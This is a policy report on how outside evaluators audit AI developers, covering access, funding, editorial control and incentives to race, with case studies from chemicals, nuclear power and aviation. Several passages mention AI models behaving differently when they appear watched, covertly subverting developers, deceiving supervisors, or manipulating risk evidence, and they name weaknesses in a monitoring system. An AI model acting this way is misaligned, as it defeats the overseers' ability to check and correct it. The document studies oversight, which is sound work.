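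Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged a related pressure after investigating the Hugging Face incident. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had shaped their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting the report. This means an evaluator with secure funding and good intentions can still soften a report.

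Other evaluators do depend on a developer's money. In September Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture would therefore fail a condition that a group of evaluators had proposed in an open letter, which was that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. Faculty may still do good technical work, but a critical report could damage a partnership worth much more to Accenture than the evaluation.

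### What an evaluator needs to see

An evaluator has to examine training records, logs of internal use and the company's monitoring system to find out whether staff ignored a warning during training and whether the system would catch an agent that misbehaved. Testing only the finished model can't show either, though it would be easier to organise because the evaluator could work from its own office. METR has argued since January 2025 that such testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, partly because models can be dangerous before release.

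Documents alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo is a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), he says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Auditors mainly need people who can explain what matters. METR's proposal for investigating incidents calls for interviews with employees as well as transcripts of what the models did.

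Evaluators also need time, because the company may not hand over everything at the start. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, so a fixed two-day contract would have ended before they could see it.

Even with good access, an evaluator may see a model behave more carefully than it usually does. In August the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models respond differently to the same tasks when the user's apparent identity changes. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers and reasoned longer and more critically when users seemed to work at AI labs. An embedded evaluator working through an employee's account could therefore get a misleading impression of how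 the model responds to other users.

Chiodo would sample a model's behavior when nothing indicates that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that evaluators can't anticipate new problems from random samples. Both are probably right, because samples of ordinary use would show whether the special tests are misleading, and the special tests could reveal dangers that haven't yet appeared in ordinary use.

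### Who controls the report

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them access similar to employees'. But two people told Reuters that as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible.

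Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

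An earlier pilot at OpenAI had stricter terms. METR and Redwood tested its system for monitoring AI agents and found several weaknesses. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

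The companies do have secrets worth protecting. An evaluator could carry one developer's methods to a competitor, or hackers could steal them from the evaluator. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own this year, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Full details of a weakness in a monitoring system could also help someone exploit it.

The same information may be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training method makes a model more likely to deceive its supervisors. The developer could legitimately want to keep the method secret, but a report that left it out might not explain why anyone should worry. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, tells Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Letting the evaluator say publicly that a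 redaction weakens the report doesn't remove this conflict, but it makes an abusive redaction more embarrassing.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

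The last exclusion could matter. If a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, the model would be harder to monitor. METR might notice the effects but be unable to examine the architecture.

METR, a nonprofit, will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted information. METR also says its report will describe the limits on its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

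METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers of evaluators that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterward. A probationary period is understandable, but it gives a new evaluator a reason to please the company while the company can block its report.

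Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Those examiners work for a government that can compel a bank to cooperate, whereas Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR. The teams also differ in size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, a consultant whose company sells security services, says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six people could investigate a few important questions well, but a favorable report from them wouldn't mean that they had examined everything.

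Working inside the company also creates social pressure. Chiodo worries that auditors with a badge and a desk will go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and find it hard to criticize people who have almost become friends. Edwards calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The NRC faces the same risk with its resident inspectors and has long limited how many years they can stay at one plant. AI evaluators could rotate too, though they would know the company less well.

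### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments as confirming safety claims or adding evidence to them. The new assignments mostly follow that approach. Apollo, for example, will examine four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. The table compares the terms of these agreements with Anthropic's. The OpenAI rows draw mainly on the documents quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter.

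| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Similar to internal risk teams, with three exclusions | No veto, and METR can question redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Claims about chemical and biological weapons | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | Two reports, with redactions and limits on using what employees say |
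| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Models and records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and test results | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

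These are serious investigations, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run. Zvi calls the assessors credible partners and is glad the work is happening, but he doesn't think it fulfils Altman's promise. The engagements are short, and none is designed to audit whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but its agreement with OpenAI covers one training run. The two have also tentatively agreed to a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't settled its scope. A company that chooses what an evaluator examines can keep it away from what worries the company's staff most, even if the evaluator reports its findings honestly.

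Goodfire is different again, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work. Zvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire would still take a risk by publishing a critical report on a developer that might one day make it another offer.

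The sharpest dispute is over assessors' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors really seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This account comes from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

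Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from unfounded gossip. But if an engineer told Apollo that managers had cut short an alarming test, and OpenAI wouldn't confirm this and no document recorded it, Apollo couldn't publish the allegation. It could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what the engineer had alleged.

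Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. A few weeks before the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the firings could make employees more cautious either way. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, later called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing.

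OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved, and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

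This is a reasonable defense of a pilot program. But Altman promised employee-like access, and employees don't normally need permission to talk to a colleague. Anthropic's published terms for METR come much closer to employee-like access. It is too early to say how either arrangement works when an evaluator finds something that could delay a valuable model.

### When Anthropic must invite a reviewer

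Anthropic embedded METR voluntarily. Version 3.4 of its safety policy, in force since July 2026, requires an external review only when a risk report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is heavily redacted.

The rule makes some sense. If the public version contains all the important evidence, any expert can review it without special access. An official review is most valuable when secrecy prevents outside experts from checking the evidence.

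But the redaction condition covers only what Anthropic removes from a report. A report can also mislead if its drafters never mention a failed test. Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and they could object to such an omission. This safeguard is useful, but it again relies on insiders.

The capability condition is also very demanding. Anthropic itself warns that by the time a model meets it, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be highly capable of manipulating the evidence. Outside review would first become compulsory when the evidence was hardest to trust. An earlier trigger would let reviewers learn how the company works while people still do most of the research.

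Anthropic decides whether a model meets the capability condition. The company's responsible scaling officer, its chief executive, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide alone that the redaction condition is met. The Trust can also request a review when neither condition applies, which makes it the most promising check in the system, but it had not used that power for the August 2026 risk report when Zvi (2026) examined the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

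Once a review begins, the terms are fairly strong. Reviewers and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic must show them a nearly complete report, and they can publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct, except for confidential information. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic also says reviewers shouldn't depend "entirely" on it and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success, but a reviewer that got most of its income from them could still qualify.

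Anthropic has sought outside reviews without waiting for the trigger. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025 and found that the redactions were justified on balance (METR, 2025). For the February 2026 report, METR saw five passages that were missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of this review and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report as the revised review anticipated. METR later reviewed two sections of the August report, in October and November.

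Voluntary reviews have therefore been more than a formality and have gone well beyond the written minimum. But Anthropic could stop them without breaking the policy, and they haven't covered every major claim. *Review of the CB risk determination*, which analyzes Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological risks from its Mythos 5.1 model, notes that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment based on nonpublic information. It argues that one was warranted because the company relied largely on subjective evidence and had become less confident in its own assessment. A weapons capability can't trigger the compulsory review, so adding a trigger at each capability threshold would be an obvious improvement.

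Anthropic also promises to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. OpenAI's new agreements include no audit of this kind. But Anthropic's audit will not assess whether the resulting decisions were safe, so an unsafe decision could pass if the right people approved it.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

The Gujarat experiment suggests taking both the payment and the choice of auditor away from the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body to do this for AI. The clearinghouse would oversee private auditing firms, accredit them against minimum standards, assign them to developers as a neutral intermediary, and help pay for audits from industry fees.

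Accreditation would deal with incompetence and the more obvious conflicts of interest. A clearinghouse could, for example, refuse to accredit a firm for work on a developer that is also its business partner. But accreditation alone would leave developers free to choose the friendliest accredited firm, as customers could with garages in New York and as manufacturers can with notified bodies in Europe. That problem might get worse if more accredited firms competed for the same clients.

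Pooled funding would weaken the link between a developer's satisfaction and an evaluator's income. If six developers each paid a hypothetical $15 million a year, the pool would have $90 million, more than METR raised in its six-month drive. But the Federation proposes opt-in fees, so a developer that disliked its auditors could leave and stop paying. The people running the pool would therefore have a reason not to upset its largest contributors. A compulsory fee would avoid this problem but would need a law.

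Who runs the clearinghouse also matters. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence, and that private auditors should therefore do the technical work under federal oversight. But a president who could pressure an agency that tests models could also pressure one that chooses the testers. Fixed rules for assigning testers, such as a lottery, would help because they are harder to interfere with quietly than an official's judgment.

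Random assignment requires enough qualified evaluators to choose from. Pollution auditors are fairly interchangeable, but AI evaluators specialise, with SecureBio working on biology and Apollo on deception. Suppose three organisations are qualified to assess biological risks. If one has a commercial tie to the developer and another is busy, random assignment will always select the third. The companies have also discussed preventing an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would conflict with METR's current roles at Anthropic and OpenAI and make evaluators more dependent on the goodwill of a single developer.

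Random rechecks may be easier to copy. The clearinghouse could pick a tenth of an evaluator's tests and have another team repeat them on the same version of the model, with the same settings and access. Different results wouldn't always mean dishonesty, because one team may be better at drawing out a model's abilities. But an evaluator who expected a recheck would have less reason to overlook a bad result. The rechecks would take a small part of the second team's time and would work even if developers still chose their main evaluator.

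None of this creates more evaluators. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team and can't audit a role in which it has none. People with those skills can usually earn more by building models. Someone who leaves a developer to become an evaluator also has a conflict of interest if they keep shares in the developer, and evaluators who might later work for a developer may be tempted to treat it leniently. Congress let the FDA charge fees, which gave it the money to hire more reviewers, but training them took years. If legislators require AI audits before there are enough qualified people, the result may be a backlog like the one that followed the EU's stricter rules for medical devices, or quick audits by people who don't know what to look for.

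## When does competition weaken voluntary safety promises, and when does it not?

Most agreements between AI companies and outside evaluators are voluntary, so a company could withdraw if a competitor began to pull ahead. Economists call this a collective action problem: every company would be better off if they all kept their promises, but each expects to gain by breaking its own. Other industries have faced this problem, and some have handled it much better than others.

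### Two companies and a promise

Imagine that companies A and B have both promised to spend an extra six months testing each new product. The table shows invented profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A breaks its promise** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps its promise, A earns 8 by breaking its own and 6 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A earns 3 by breaking its own and 2 by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking its promise whatever B does, and so does B in turn. Both end up with 3 instead of 6, because neither has gained a lead and both are selling a riskier product.

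Liability, inspection and a shared reputation all change these profits, but not equally.

| What changes | If B keeps its promise, A earns | If B breaks its promise, A earns | A's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 by keeping, 8 by breaking | 2 by keeping, 3 by breaking | Break |
| Liability for accidents costs a promise-breaker 2.5 on average | 6 or 5.5 | 2 or 0.5 | Keep |
| An inspector has a 50% chance of catching a promise-breaker and fines it 5 | 6 or 5.5 | 2 or 0.5 | Keep |
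| Each broken promise costs both companies 0.8 in lost public trust | 6 or 7.2 | 1.2 or 1.4 | Break |

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. An expected cost of $2.5 billion might represent a 10% chance of an accident that does $25 billion of damage. If A has only $15 billion, its expected cost falls to $1.5 billion, and it would again gain by breaking a promise that B kept. Inspection can work before anyone is hurt, but only if the inspector can find the breach.

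A shared reputation doesn't change A's best reply in this example, because A ignores the 0.8 that B loses because of A's conduct. But it makes the outcome worse when both companies break their promises, since each then earns 1.4. That would give the companies more reason to want an arrangement that binds them both.

A could also make its promise conditional on B's conduct. Suppose that A will keep testing until B cheats, and then never again, and that B makes the same threat. A cheater earns 8 once and 3 in every later round, while an honest company earns 6 each time. If *d* is the probability that there will be another round, honesty pays when

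6/(1 − *d*) ≥ 8 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*), so *d* ≥ 0.4

If the victim takes two rounds to notice the cheating, the required probability rises to about 63%. Inspection exposes cheating sooner, so it helps even without fines. But the threat won't deter a company that expects its next product to win the market permanently.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a competition of that kind, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. It rests on these assumptions:

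1. Each of *n* teams has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
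5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The variable *e* measures enmity, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds *x* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *x*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

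*s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, μ = 2 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The next table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, keeping μ at 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
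| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always increases the danger, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead.

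The results on the number of teams and on information have exceptions. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams reduces the risk of disaster. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers that risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. When skill matters little and enmity is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than keeping it private.

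In the model, knowledge about capability causes the trouble. Publishing test scores could therefore be harmful if it showed rivals how close the race is. But the model doesn't examine the effect of an inspector reporting whether companies have kept their safety promises, so it doesn't show that outside inspection is dangerous.

### Is the race that bad?

The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, objected that a system may need some safety to work well. Teams would then want a minimum level of safety even in a fierce race.

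Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written at OpenAI, raises a more basic doubt about whether coming first is worth so much. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and wait until the rules are clearer. Competition in AI development may also continue indefinitely, which would give companies repeated chances to reward or punish one another.

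They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to the profits in the first table: a larger reward when everyone keeps the promise, a smaller loss for a company that keeps it alone, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse result when everyone cheats. The fifth is trust. In the first table, trust makes no difference, because A should break its promise even if it is certain B will keep its own. But if customers punished a lone cheater so that it earned 5.5 instead of 8, A should keep its promise if it thought B was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Below that level, suspicion alone would be enough reason for A to break its promise.

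Drug companies also want to be first, yet they do not usually race to sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and customers' caution have kept safety there above a minimum level. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm could fall on people who never bought it, and the damage could exceed what any company can pay. Very fast progress would also make the competition more like a single round than a repeated game.

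### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has tried relying on a shared reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the main US trade association created a program called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

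The program listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could do so by redesigning a factory or using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress. The association could expel members that ignored the rules but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

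*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the program with emissions data that factories must report to the government. The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

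The size of this gap is uncertain. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members were improving, but King and Lenox found no sign that the program made them improve faster.

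The program's effect is also hard to separate from differences between the companies that chose to join and those that did not. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used facts about a company's other plants to address this problem. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, which might lead the whole company to join without directly affecting pollution at its plant in Louisiana. The published study covers 1988 to 2001 and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants, which would cancel about four years of the industry's average progress. The draft, which used a smaller sample and mostly measured pollution per employee, found no effect on average and increases of 7% to 9% in only a few versions of the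 analysis. The evidence that the program failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

The same two researchers found a much more favorable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of 0.66 per 100. Even at this lower rate, membership would have avoided losses of $180 million a year.

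Both findings could be right, because a promise is easier to keep when breaking it would also hurt the company. An explosion injures a company's own workers, stops production and makes the news, so a manager has good reasons to adopt practices that prevent one. Routine pollution mostly harms neighbors, who may not know where it came from.

Defenders of Responsible Care said the early research described an outdated program. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie of the trade association pointed to a new management system and outside verification of a new security program. From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify every member's management system and recertify it every three years. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members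 with other chemical plants before and after this change. Their preliminary results show no significant extra fall in members' emissions.

This program shows that an outside auditor may not be enough. Its auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the program set no limit on pollution.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that owned American nuclear plants realised that one careless operator could turn the public and the regulator against all of them, and within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US nuclear plant operator joined. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

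INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts from other power companies to review each plant about every two years. Chief executives receive the criticism in person, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO also grades each plant and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face peers who know its grade.

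The owners' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also considers the grades when it sets premiums. If a disaster causes more damage to the public than the plant's insurance covers, federal law can require every reactor owner to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. A company with four reactors could owe about $664 million for a competitor's mistake.

In a blog post on insurance and AI, Reddy suggests that companies created INPO partly because of this shared liability. Liability can't have been the main reason, because the maximum contribution in 1979 was only $5 million per reactor. Fear of losing the right to operate probably mattered much more, although the larger sums now at stake give owners another reason to watch each other.

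The NRC, the regulator behind INPO, closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote the owner a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, which led to a shutdown in one case. They also quote a description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" by the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose book on INPO called it highly successful. The NRC's recent cuts to inspections may show how much INPO's influence depends on the regulator.

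INPO also started with an easier problem than the chemical industry did. It had few members, and most were local monopolies whose prices the government set, so a safer plant did not lose customers to a cheaper one. But around 2000, about half of US reactors passed to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman found that safety didn't deteriorate after these transfers and improved on some measures. One likely reason is that a badly run reactor is often out of service. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in sales each day it is shut.

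It is less certain that INPO improved safety than its reputation suggests. Every operator joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, the accident that led to INPO's creation, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it.

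### Aviation's reporting programs

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to TWA.

In 1976 the FAA opened a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to confess to the agency that can punish them, and NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA also normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Reporting a mistake therefore carries little risk for the pilot, while hiding it could lead to a suspension if someone finds out. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

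Many airlines have since set up their own programs, in which the company, the FAA and usually the pilots' union review reports together and agree on what to fix. In the late 1990s, the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. It studied past crashes, chose the most useful precautions and aimed to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years. By the team's own estimate, the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Some of that drop came from better technology and from compulsory rules, such as the FAA's requirement for equipment that warns pilots of high ground.

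*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) treats industry groups as key to the safety gains in aviation and nuclear power, and offers them as a model for AI developers. Airlines have an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because one airline's crash frightens passengers away from its competitors too. But safety reports help only if someone acts on them. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, an American pilot filed a report complaining that the airplane's manual was inadequate, but the MAX kept flying. The industry's voluntary programs had not restrained Boeing in its rivalry with Airbus either.

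### Why some programs worked

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Aviation reporting programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of a problem | Mostly the company itself | Visiting experts, other chief executives, the insurer | NASA, or the airline, union and FAA |
| What carelessness or concealment costs | Embarrassment | A bad grade, higher premiums, a possible report to the regulator | Loss of protection from penalties |
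| Who suffers from an accident elsewhere | The whole industry's reputation | Every owner, who may also have to pay | Other airlines, through lost passengers |
| Role of the regulator | Separate from the program | Can inspect and close a plant | Takes part and can impose rules |

All three industries had a shared reputation to protect, so reputation can't explain why their results differ. The more successful programs let someone outside the company see its problems, gave companies or their staff a reason not to hide them, and had a regulator that could step in. Three industries are too few to determine how much each feature contributed, and nuclear operators also faced little competition at first.

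The history of Responsible Care suggests that visibility is not enough by itself, since outside certification had no clear effect on emissions. King and Lenox propose that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to recognise poor performance and do not compete with the company they are judging. Andrew King later added, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programs include forums for revising their rules. Such forums matter in a fast-moving industry, where a fixed code could soon be out of date.

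After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government's commission recommended that the oil industry create a body like INPO. In *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary for the British rail industry, Morse stresses that the commission wanted self-policing as a "supplement" to government regulation. A trade association would struggle to replace the regulator even if its members wanted it to. Competition law often limits the penalties companies can impose on one another, because an agreement to punish a rival for moving too fast can look like a cartel.

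## Have AI companies kept their safety commitments under competition?

AI developers have kept many of the safety commitments that required little of them, and have weakened some that could have stopped them from building or releasing a model. Anthropic and others have cited competition as a reason. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, testing and releases that no law required them to stop.

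### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included having people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models from theft, and publishing reports on what the models could do. The government did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

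Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

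The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such models got full marks automatically. They did worst on protecting model weights, the parameters that a thief would need in order to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores they describe.)

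A company that scored zero may still have protected its models, because the researchers gave credit only for evidence that the company itself had published. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it in detail. The study also covers a single moment, so it can't show whether companies behaved better after signing, or worse as competition grew.

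In its results, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include several of the companies competing hardest to build the best models, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The forum's members may just publish more, but competition evidently didn't stop them from meeting most of the indicators.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a more demanding set of commitments, and four others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. But the companies set their own thresholds, so a company could keep the second promise by setting them high.

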